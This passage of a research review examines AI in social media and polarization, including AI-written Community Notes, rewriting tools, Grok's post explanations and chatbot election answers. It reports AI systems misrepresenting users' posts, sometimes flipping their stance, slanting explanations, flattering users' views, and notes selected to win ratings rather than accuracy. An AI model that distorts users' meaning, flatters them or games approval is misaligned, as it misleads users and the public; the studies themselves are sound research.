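2. Two versions of Grok each research the remaining posts and write up to three drafts per post. One version has had further training on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. Another model selects the best draft from each version, and several filters reject notes that seem unlikely to win approval.
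4. People rate the notes that remain. A further model checks the ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after as few as three.

In June 2026, the largest list of candidates contained 682,889 posts. The first model kept 116,649, Grok drafted notes for 76,787, the filters let through notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. Predictions of human approval therefore removed far more drafts than human raters did.

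The system uses raters' time efficiently. It supplied 52% of the notes X showed that month while using 22% of the ratings. The number of notes X showed each day rose by 86% from September 2025 to September 2026. AI wrote all the notes on 42% of the posts that had an approved note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write an alternative, but people may also have stopped looking for posts that an AI would probably reach first.

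A more direct form of feedback has worked less well so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using written suggestions from raters. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision improved the notes' scores, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had five raters, while the median was 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings again, so the low figure partly reflects the penalty on notes with few ratings. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints also improved notes less than other suggestions did.

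### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes uses cross-camp approval to select notes on other people's posts. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses approval to write a statement on behalf of people who disagree with each other. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion.

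Members of a group first write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second, called a reward model, predicts how strongly the members would endorse each one. The members then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it in response. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, a modest advantage. The machine's statements also included minority views as well as the majority's.

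Tessler and colleagues found that participants' positions often moved closer together after the process. This is direct evidence about how far apart people's opinions are, which the research on Community Notes lacks. But the participants had agreed to take part in a structured discussion, so the result may not apply to people scrolling through a feed.

Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions. The machine also gives participants no information about the issue, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so a group could endorse a statement that is wrong. A follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026),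 partly answers the first objection. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, leaving the disagreement for a vote or a negotiation.

More recent work tries to reduce the effort of taking part, since participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could include many more people, but models would then also provide the endorsements, unless the people they represent checked the result.

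### When a text is written to win the rating

The Community Notes formula works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the note. Support from one camp still counts for little, and people still make the final decision. However, a high score is less informative about a note written by a model. Human authors also want approval, but they don't draft tens of thousands of notes a month and submit only those that a model expects to succeed.

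Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error that raters rarely notice, and these drafts are twice as likely to win approval because they are simpler and more confidently worded. Errors then make up about 10% of the approved notes. If a filter trained on past ratings favors the same drafts and doubles their odds again, the figure rises to about 17%. Selection has then more than tripled the error rate, even though every note that appears has support from both camps.

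There is no evidence that this has happened on X. In Li and Bakker's study, raters' tags indicated that the AI notes were more neutral and had better sources, and one of the Community Writer's filters compares a note's sources with the images in the post. But the 97% accuracy that Miller and colleagues cite for notes about COVID-19 and vaccines comes from a study published in 2024, before AI writers arrived.

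The reward for approval also affects which posts get notes. X lets an AI writer submit 50 notes a day if its approval rate, after subtracting notes rated unhelpful, is 10%, and 500 a day if it is 20%. If notes on divisive posts fail more often, a writer can raise its quota tenfold by avoiding those posts. Early withdrawal may also let a few hostile raters remove an AI note before most people have seen it. The algorithm learns raters' viewpoints from their disagreements, so a supply of notes that nobody objects to would make it harder to tell which camp a new rater belongs to.

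A statement of what a group thinks is largely correct if the members sincerely endorse it, but the model could win their endorsement by leaving out whatever they disagree about. Asking members what is missing would help to reveal this. A note can be popular and still be false, so X would need people to check a random sample of notes against the sources. It would also have to keep their verdicts out of the training data so that the writers could not learn to satisfy the checkers as well.

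## AI systems that rewrite or explain other people's posts

AI-written Community Notes appear only after people in both camps have approved them, but most AI text on social platforms needs no such approval. LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts with AI for more than two years, until 2026, and X has a button that makes Grok explain a post to readers. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examine how such tools could affect opinion across a network. In their study, the AI changes what people receive from one another, while the ties between them stay the same.

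### Posts that change sides

The researchers gave nine language models texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models improved tweets in one task and turned one-sentence arguments into posts in the other. The researchers told them to write clear and concise posts that kept "the user's voice and meaning". Eight of the models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, have downloadable weights. The ninth was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

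Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after the edit. On most topics, a model's edits shifted the scores in one direction, and that direction was mostly the same across models. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions the edits favored, and atheism and the death penalty among those they went against.

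The main results leave out edits that ended up on the opposite side from the original, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. But these flips were common, and on many topics they were much more common in one direction than the other. The table gives the share of posts on each side that switched sides after editing.

| Topic | Gemma (12B): against → in favor | Gemma (12B): in favor → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favor | gpt-5.6-luna: in favor → against |
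|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Marijuana legalization | 26% | 1.3% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Some rewrites reverse a post's stance because the model misses sarcasm. One tweet mocked alarm about cracking ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a Ministral model turned it into an earnest call for climate action. Other reversals are harder to explain. Llama rewrote a tweet that called abortion murder as a message of encouragement with the hashtag "#ProChoice". OpenAI's model reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, so a better model seems to help, but OpenAI's model still reversed the stance of about a fifth of the anti-feminist tweets.

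A model's stated opinion predicts part of the shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models complete a statement of belief about each topic and compared each statement's score with the average shift in the edited tweets. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. This estimate is uncertain because the comparison seems to rest on five models and six topics, and the models are too similar for the thirty model-topic pairs to count as independent observations. On atheism, the models stated favorable opinions but edited posts against it. A developer who only asks a model for its views could therefore miss a slant in its editing.

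### What the stance scores measure

Five embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, scored the posts on each topic. Each model compared a post with the average of the human-written texts labeled "in favor" and the average of those labeled "against". The closer the post was to the "in favor" average, relative to the "against" average, the higher its score. Tsirtsis and colleagues then averaged the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

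The combined score put 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. Accuracy was lowest on feminism, at 82%. Abortion is the only topic in both datasets, and accuracy on it stayed at 83–84% when the reference texts came from the other dataset.

But the study also treats the score as the strength of an opinion, when it is actually the software's confidence that a post is in favor. Clearer wording can raise that confidence without changing the opinion. In one example, a supporter of Hillary Clinton jokes that her campaign should stop sending emails and adds a hashtag about still voting for her. The edited version makes the same joke and promise in a more cheerful tone, and the score rises from 0.72 to 0.98.

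Clearer wording alone should make supporters' posts read as more supportive and opponents' posts as more opposed, so it can't easily explain a shift in one direction. A more positive tone might. Gemma's edits shifted tweets in favor of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which would be an odd political preference but makes sense if polishing makes posts more positive and positive posts resemble supportive ones. Tone can't fully explain the shifts, because the edits also moved posts against the death penalty and atheism.

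As a check, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views of varying strength. The more liberal the instruction, the more the edits favored Clinton and the less they favored Trump, so the score responds to political slant. But the check doesn't show that a politically neutral edit would register as no shift. If a positive tone raises the score, even a neutral edit could appear to favor a candidate. The lopsided flips are better evidence of a real slant than the average shifts. Human readers could settle whether the slant is real by rating the edited posts, as Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest.

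### The invisible neighbor

To work out what slanted edits would do to a population, the paper extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Each person's weights add up to 1, and at every step

zᵢ ← λsᵢ + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ

Here λ is stubbornness, the share of each update that a person gives to their innate opinion, and yⱼ is the opinion that readers perceive in contact *j*'s post. (The paper lets stubbornness vary between people. A single value keeps the formulas short.) Without AI, yⱼ is simply zⱼ. With it, readers perceive a post with opinion *x* as

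mx + (1 − m)v

The number *v* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion survives. If m = 0.9 and v = 0.7, a post at 0.2 reads as 0.25, a post at 0.5 as 0.52 and a post at 0.8 as 0.79. Substituting this into the update rule gives

zᵢ ← λsᵢ + m(1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ + (1 − m)(1 − λ)v

The last term is the same for everyone. A contact who influenced the whole population and never changed their mind would add exactly this term, so Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with the fixed opinion *v*. The AI's weight comes out of the share that human contacts used to have.

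The opinions always settle at a single resting point, because each step multiplies the largest remaining distance from it by at most m(1 − λ), which is less than 1. If W is the table of weights and **1** is a list of ones, the resting point is

z = (I − m(1 − λ)W)⁻¹ [λs + (1 − m)(1 − λ)v**1**]

When everyone is equally stubborn and has a total audience of 1, as happens when ties are symmetric, the average opinion is a weighted average of the average innate opinion, with weight λ, and the AI's neutral point, with weight (1 − m)(1 − λ). Reweighting symmetric ties can't move the average, but an AI with an off-center neutral point can.

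### Two groups with an AI between them

The numbers in this example don't come from the paper. Two equal groups have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, and 90% of the influence on each person comes from their own group. The AI has m = 0.9 and v = 0.7, as above.

Without the AI, the gap *g* between the groups settles where g = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8g. The first term is the innate gap of 0.6, multiplied by the 20% weight that people's innate opinions have in each update. Their contacts' opinions have the other 80%. People hear 90% from their own side and 10% from the other, so the average opinions that the two groups hear differ by (0.9 − 0.1)g, or 0.8g. Solving the equation gives a gap of 0.333, with opinions at 0.333 and 0.667. The AI shrinks the second term by a tenth, which reduces the gap to 0.283.

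The average opinion moves from 0.5 to 0.557, nearly three times the 0.02 by which the AI shifts a post at 0.5. The effect grows because people also absorb earlier AI edits through each other. Each update draws 20% from innate opinions, 8% from the AI and 72% from other people, whose opinions are themselves made of innate opinions and earlier AI edits. Once opinions settle, the average therefore depends only on innate opinions and the AI, weighted 20 to 8, which makes the AI's share 8/28, or 29%.

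| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.500 | |
| AI with v = 0.7 | 0.416 | 0.699 | 0.557 | −28% |
| AI with v = 0.5 | 0.358 | 0.642 | 0.500 | −28% |
| No AI, 14% of influence from the other group | 0.358 | 0.642 | 0.500 | −28% |
| AI that exaggerates by 10% | 0.297 | 0.703 | 0.500 | +48% |

When everyone is equally stubborn, *v* shifts all opinions by the same amount and has no effect on polarization, which depends on *m*. If a platform reported only the 28% fall in polarization, readers couldn't tell whether its AI had a slant. A planner could get the same fall without moving the average opinion by raising the other group's share of influence from 10% to 14%.

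The last row departs from the paper's assumption that *m* is below 1. An AI with *m* below 1 always pulls posts toward its neutral point, but many of the real edits made posts more emphatic. In the published examples, a tweet supporting feminism went from 0.70 to 0.97, and a tweet that the software scored as opposed to atheism went from 0.23 to 0.06. If an AI editor moves every opinion 10% further from the midpoint, polarization in this example rises by almost half. Tsirtsis and colleagues report effects on the average opinion but not on polarization, so it is still unclear whether real editing tools narrow or widen divisions.

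Whether a person moves up or down also depends on changes elsewhere in the network. The paper needs a correction here, because it says the direction depends on whether *v* is above or below the opinions the person's contacts would have expressed without AI. In the example with v = 0.6, *v* is below the average of 0.633 that group 2 hears, but group 2 still moves up slightly, from 0.667 to 0.670, because group 1 has moved up a lot.

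### How much amplification to expect

For equally stubborn people with equal audiences, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the shift in the average equals the AI's one-off bias, meaning its average effect on innate opinions before anyone influences anyone, multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

This factor is larger when *m* is closer to 1, so repetition amplifies subtle edits proportionally more than heavy ones, though heavy edits still have the larger total effect. Stubbornness matters more than *m*. The next table shows the effect of varying how much weight people give to others, with *m* fixed at 0.9 and the one-off bias at 0.02.

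| Others' share of each update | Factor | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7 | 0.095 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 0.057 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.002 |

When others supply less than about 53% of each update, the network dampens the bias instead of amplifying it. The Facebook experiment with like-minded posts makes it unlikely that a feed supplies as much as 70% or 80%. People also influence one another in conversations that no AI edits, so they could be very open to one another even if their feeds matter little. But if others supply 80% of each update and only a tenth of that comes through edited posts, the average in the two-group example moves by 0.008, less than half the shift in a single edited post at 0.5.

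The paper's simulations assumed strong influence and used real social networks. The main one had 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follows, and others used Facebook and Google Plus networks. Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. They let only some users adopt the AI, which then edited all of those users' posts. In the main runs, average stubbornness was 0.3. Innate opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, with 40% of users on the favorable side.

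On abortion, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side without AI and became more favorable as more users adopted the AI. Topics with more biased edits had larger shifts in average opinion. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the minority. Partial adoption can still produce most of the shift. In the two-group example, if 60% of each group adopts the AI, the average moves by 0.039, which is 68% of the shift under full adoption.

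With 60% adoption, the shift on abortion was as much as 8.9 times the one-off bias, which is an extreme value. The formula above gives a factor of 8.9 only if people give their innate opinion at most about a tenth of the weight in each update. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the factor can't exceed 2.3. However, the formula doesn't strictly apply to curved transformations and one-way follows, and the ratio also becomes large when the one-off bias is close to zero.

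With the fitted curves, the average opinion on Twitter and Google Plus settled, but some users' opinions never did. The researchers also tried a version in which people become less stubborn when their contacts disagree with them, and opinionated people use the AI less. The AI's effect shrank when stubbornness responded more strongly to disagreement, and grew when AI use responded more strongly to how opinionated people were. Both results are puzzling, because in the main model the effect is stronger when people are less stubborn and use the AI more.

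These simulations use real edits, but nobody has measured whether reading the edited posts changes anyone's opinion. Readers might also learn to discount posts that sound polished, which would bring the opinion they perceive closer to the author's own.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

A platform can change an AI's slant by changing its instructions. X publishes the instructions for its "Explain this post" feature, which let Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduce the feature. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets that were still online, each from a different account, and had Grok explain every tweet five times. Each explanation has three bullet points, giving 1,170 claims in total. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, classified each claim as favoring abortion rights, opposing them or neutral.

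When Grok explained pro-choice tweets, 35% of its claims supported the tweet's position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life tweets. After allowing for repeated explanations of the same tweet, the researchers estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one (95% interval from 9 to 38), and 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice tweet than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

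The instructions contain four guidelines for good explanations. The researchers removed them one at a time and found that only one significantly affected the slant: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap in contradiction by 5 (2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. The University of Oxford summary attributes the slant to the words about mainstream narratives. But the test removed the whole sentence, so the word "based", internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions, may also have contributed.

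GPT-5.4 could have its own bias in classifying claims, and one of the five examples it received of claims against abortion was a duplicate. These problems might affect the size of the original gap, but they are less likely to explain the guideline's effect, because the same model classified the claims with and without the guideline, for the same tweets. The evidence that the guideline caused the slant is therefore fairly strong for these 78 tweets. They date from 2016 and cover one topic, so the result may not hold for Grok's explanations of current posts on taxes or immigration. The audit also didn't check whether the claims were true, and an accurate explanation can still favor one side through its choice of facts.

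Grok doesn't behave much like the invisible neighbor. A neighbor with a fixed pro-life opinion would argue against pro-choice tweets, but Grok supported them more than three times as often as it opposed them. It mostly echoed the tweets it explained, though more so for one side. If readers take such explanations as confirmation, the effect could resemble the exaggerating AI in the table more than the moderating one. Readers also see the original tweet next to the explanation, whereas the model assumes they see only the altered version.

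### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. As Tsirtsis and colleagues explain, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression.

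The European Commission has started to apply these duties to feeds. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding in November 2026 about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission faults how TikTok assessed and mitigated the risk that its feed repeatedly shows people videos about, for example, sadness or body image. TikTok disputes the finding and could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In July, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the Commission also listed personalized recommendations among the addictive features of Facebook and Instagram. These cases concern well-being rather than polarization, but they show that the Commission will treat a ranking system's design as a risk in itself.

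AI that rewrites speech falls mainly under the AI Act. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages, so Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of it as not yet in force is out of date. The ban on harmful manipulation and deception has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It would be hard to apply that ban to a slight and perhaps unintended slant in a post editor.

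The paper finds gaps in the Act's other rules:

- Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted editing.
- Developers of the largest models must assess systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slanted edits qualify, because the Act has illegal, false or discriminatory content in mind.
- Systems "intended" to influence elections or voting count as high-risk. An editing tool has a different purpose, whatever its effects.

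The most relevant part is Article 50, on transparency, which requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated text. Search Engine Journal quotes an exemption for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input or its "semantics", and the European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. Whether a post improver is exempt may therefore depend on whether it preserves meaning, which the nine models often failed to do. A provider could point to its instruction to keep the user's meaning, but given the flip rates, that instruction is poor evidence of what the tool does.

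Platforms and others who deploy AI must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A user who approves an edited post might meet that condition. X has a weaker claim to the exemption because no person reviews Grok's explanations, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think the duty would apply to platforms only in specific cases. A label identifying Grok as the author would repeat what X's users already know and wouldn't show them which way the explanation leans.

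The researchers conclude that slanting people's posts is problematic but legal. Their reading of the AI Act is persuasive, but they may be too pessimistic about the Digital Services Act. They argue that courts might not recognize a systemic risk until research shows that slanted edits change opinions or votes, but Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. X's explain button is part of a very large platform, and an audit has already traced a political slant to one of the button's instructions, so the Commission could reasonably ask X whether it assessed that risk. A clearer gap is that platforms must disclose their ranking parameters but not the instructions behind their AI features. Outsiders could audit Grok because X chose to publish its instructions.

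Later changes have mostly affected timing. The transparency duties began on August 2, 2026, but systems that generate synthetic content had until December 2 (Akin Gump, *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on these duties are not binding. A new regulation postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). Raposo dismisses the reform as more cosmetic than real (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). It did add a ban on AI systems that produce nonconsensual sexual images, which took effect in December 2026.

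That ban followed a scandal in which X users had Grok undress people in photos, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the Commission's investigation as a test of whether the systemic-risk rules work, and asks what regulators could do about more contested content if they fail in a case like this. Enforcement against X has made some progress. In July the Commission approved the company's plan for correcting earlier violations (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Sexual images of children are illegal everywhere in the EU, and anyone who sees one can recognize the harm. By contrast, detecting the slant in Grok's explanations took 1,170 classified claims, and people who agree with the slant may not consider it harmful.

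## AI assistants that choose sources and write the answer

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a Senate race gets one answer instead of a list of posts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how surveys word the question. Developers can change which sources an assistant retrieves and cites, what its answer says, and how much the answer adapts to the user. Each of these has an inexact counterpart in feed ranking.

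Choosing sources is the step most like changing tie weights, because it affects how often each outlet reaches a reader. But the reader sees an answer the model wrote from those sources and may never open the outlet's page, so counting citations doesn't measure exposure the way counting posts in a feed does.

Deciding what the answer says is like ranking a feed's posts by their content, except that the assistant writes new text instead of distributing what people have already posted. It can therefore give millions of people an opinion that none of their contacts holds.

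Adapting the answer to the user resembles personalized recommendation, but a personalized feed still connects like-minded people, who differ a little and moderate one another. An assistant that agrees with its user does not connect the user to another person who could moderate their views.

### One answer for everyone, or one for each user

The choice between a common answer and an adapted one has opposite effects on polarization in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The calculation below is our own and does not come from a published paper. Suppose ties are symmetric and an assistant gives everyone the same opinion *v*, which each person weighs at *w* on top of their existing ties. The condition for opinions to rest gains one term:

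zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) + w (zᵢ − v) = sᵢ

When we add this up over everyone, the pulls between people cancel, which leaves

new average = (old average + wv) / (1 + w)

Subtracting the average from everyone's opinion gives

((1 + w)I + L)(z − z̄) = s − s̄

The assistant's opinion *v* has dropped out, leaving only its weight *w*, so polarization falls by the same amount whatever the assistant's opinion is. A larger *w* reduces the total squared distance from the average, although an individual can end up slightly further from it, as person 1 does in the table below.

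If the assistant instead tells each person their own innate opinion, the extra term becomes w(zᵢ − sᵢ). Dividing the equation by 1 + w then gives the original condition with the weight of every tie between people divided by 1 + w. The average opinion stays the same, and polarization rises toward the polarization of the innate opinions.

The table applies this to the earlier example, where three people have innate opinions of 0, 0 and 1, and persons 1 and 3 share a tie of weight 1. The assistant's weight is also 1.

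| Assistant | Expressed opinions | Average | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333, 0, 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Same answer for all, v = 0 | 0.125, 0, 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.073 |
| Same answer for all, v = 1 | 0.625, 0.5, 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.073 |
| Mirrors innate opinions | 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| Mirrors current opinions | 0.333, 0, 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

In the last row, an assistant that repeats whatever its user currently thinks slows the change in opinions but doesn't affect where they settle. Once a person's opinion has settled, it equals their average, so including it once more doesn't move that average.

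The common answer works like the invisible neighbor in the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, except that the neighbor takes its weight from human contacts, while the assistant's weight here is added to theirs. If the assistant replaces human contact, polarization is no longer guaranteed to fall. Suppose persons 1 and 3 halve the tie between them and give the freed weight of 0.5 to an assistant that expresses the same opinion to both. The gap between their opinions widens from 0.333 to 0.400, because the assistant pulls each of them less than the other person did.

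Real assistants fall somewhere between giving one answer and mirroring. For two equal and opposing camps, the same equations show that an added assistant narrows the gap if the opinions it gives the two camps are closer together than the opinions they already express. Otherwise it widens the gap.

### How far ChatGPT's answers follow the user

The Princeton group measured this adaptation in people's own accounts. From October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent the same kinds of political questions through their accounts. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies scored the answers for slant, without being shown which ones had used memory, on a seven-point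 scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans).

With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. Memory therefore moved the answers that Democrats and Republicans read roughly 0.17 points apart, on a scale six points long. When people asked for voting advice, the answers recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 cases, both with memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. OpenAI has written that its customization settings "don't change the facts". Memory can also leave the facts unchanged and still slant an answer by affecting which facts it includes.

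Partisans disagree by far more than 3% of the scale on most issues, so by the rule above, ChatGPT seems much closer to giving everyone the same answer than to reflecting each user's views. The comparison is rough because the slant of an answer and a person's opinion are different quantities. The figures are also preliminary, and ChatGPT may adapt to users even with memory off, since it often still has access to their name and approximate location.

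Individual answers can change much more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation, because ChatGPT doesn't always give the same answer.

People can also get answers that match their politics by choosing an assistant that leans the same way. Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, asked Grok and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the results, which TechCrunch first reported. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. District politics made limited difference, with GPT choosing the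 Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

If persons 1 and 2 in the table used an assistant with *v* = 0 and person 3 used one with *v* = 1, polarization would rise to 0.292, the same as with mirroring, although neither assistant adapts to anyone. The effect is worse for moderates. Two people with no ties and innate opinions of 0.4 and 0.6 would settle at 0.2 and 0.8 if each used the assistant closer to their own opinion, again with a weight of 1.

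OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton result of 2 recommendations in 576 answers supports OpenAI's objection. Forced choices show which way a model leans when it isn't allowed to give a balanced answer, but few users impose that restriction.

Models seem to differ less when they write at length. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). Most of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated strongly on migration, crime and gender. Results may be less uniform in the United States. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting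 decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports clearer partisan slants in some chatbots than in others.

The middle is itself a value of *v*. If most assistants give answers near the middle of a country's party system, the model predicts less polarization and an average opinion that drifts toward that middle.

### Questions that already lean one way

Everyone in the Princeton audit sent questions the researchers had written. In ordinary use, people write their own, and a question about the benefits of a policy tends to get a different answer from a question about its drawbacks. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether talking to an assistant makes people's questions more one-sided.

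Sharma and colleagues asked 115 Americans to research one of three topics, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a conversational one built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. For each person, the researchers calculated the share of questions that favored the person's existing view minus the share that went against it.

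This difference was 1% with ordinary search, 15% with conversational search and 16% when the conversational answers had links. The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. Afterward, users of conversational search agreed with an article on their own side about 1.8 points more than with one on the other side, on a five-point scale. For users of ordinary search, the gap was 0.8 points. Sharma and colleagues count this as a form of polarization, but people's positions on the issue itself hadn't changed.

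A second experiment comes close to a test of flattery. Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people and gave about half of them an assistant that favored their existing view. It retrieved only supportive and neutral documents and was instructed to take the user's side. The other half got an assistant biased against their view. The conversational groups from the first experiment served as the neutral comparison.

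| | Agreeing | Neutral | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of questions | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| One-sidedness of essays | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Move further toward own side, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

People who talked to an assistant that agreed with them asked far more one-sided questions, which would then lead to more answers that agreed with them. On average they didn't rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral assistant, and users who don't notice the flattery have no reason to correct for it.

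The evidence that the agreeing assistant changed opinions is weaker. The difference between its group and the neutral group just misses statistical significance, and participants were not randomly assigned between those two groups, because the neutral participants came from the earlier experiment. Participants were randomly assigned to the agreeing or the opposing assistant, but the difference in attitudes between those groups, 0.27 against 0.08, was not significant.

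How quickly an assistant updates its picture of the user also matters, because a slow one mirrors views the user used to hold. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values. At each step, the estimate moves a fixed share of the way toward the user's current values, while the user drifts toward the estimate. If that share is 5% and the user changes their mind, the estimate takes 14 steps to get halfway to the new view, and meanwhile it pulls the user back toward the old one.

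Once the user stops changing, the estimate catches up and the pull disappears, as in the last row of the first table. An estimate that never updates would keep pulling the user back toward their starting values, which is the mirroring that raises polarization. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. They also assume that people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so a user can stay with an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of step with the world around them. This assumption is plausible but untested in the model.

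### Which outlets reach the answer

A developer could try to influence an AI assistant's answers through the sources it uses. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) provide the broadest comparison of the sources in AI answers with ordinary search results. They ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries, and compared the AI answers at the top of the page with the links below. The AI answers cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They also cited more low-credibility sources and relied more on the 1,000 most visited websites.

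This doesn't establish that AI answers lean right. Google's ordinary results tend to favor left-leaning outlets, according to earlier audits summarized in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), so a shift to the right could bring the mix closer to balance. Many of the searches were also about shopping, health or general knowledge, where a website's political leaning may be irrelevant to the information it provides.

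Aral and colleagues' finding about variety is more relevant to polarization. In every category, AI answers differed less from one another than ordinary results did. A common answer requires fewer sources and more uniform text, which in the model reduce polarization but give whoever sets the answer more influence over the average.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic service that answers questions using web search. Of the references that could be matched to survey data, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. This figure doesn't show whether the answers leaned right, because it measures who reads an outlet and not what the cited article says. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Ranking feeds by tie strength would probably not have excluded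 the most popular source entirely.

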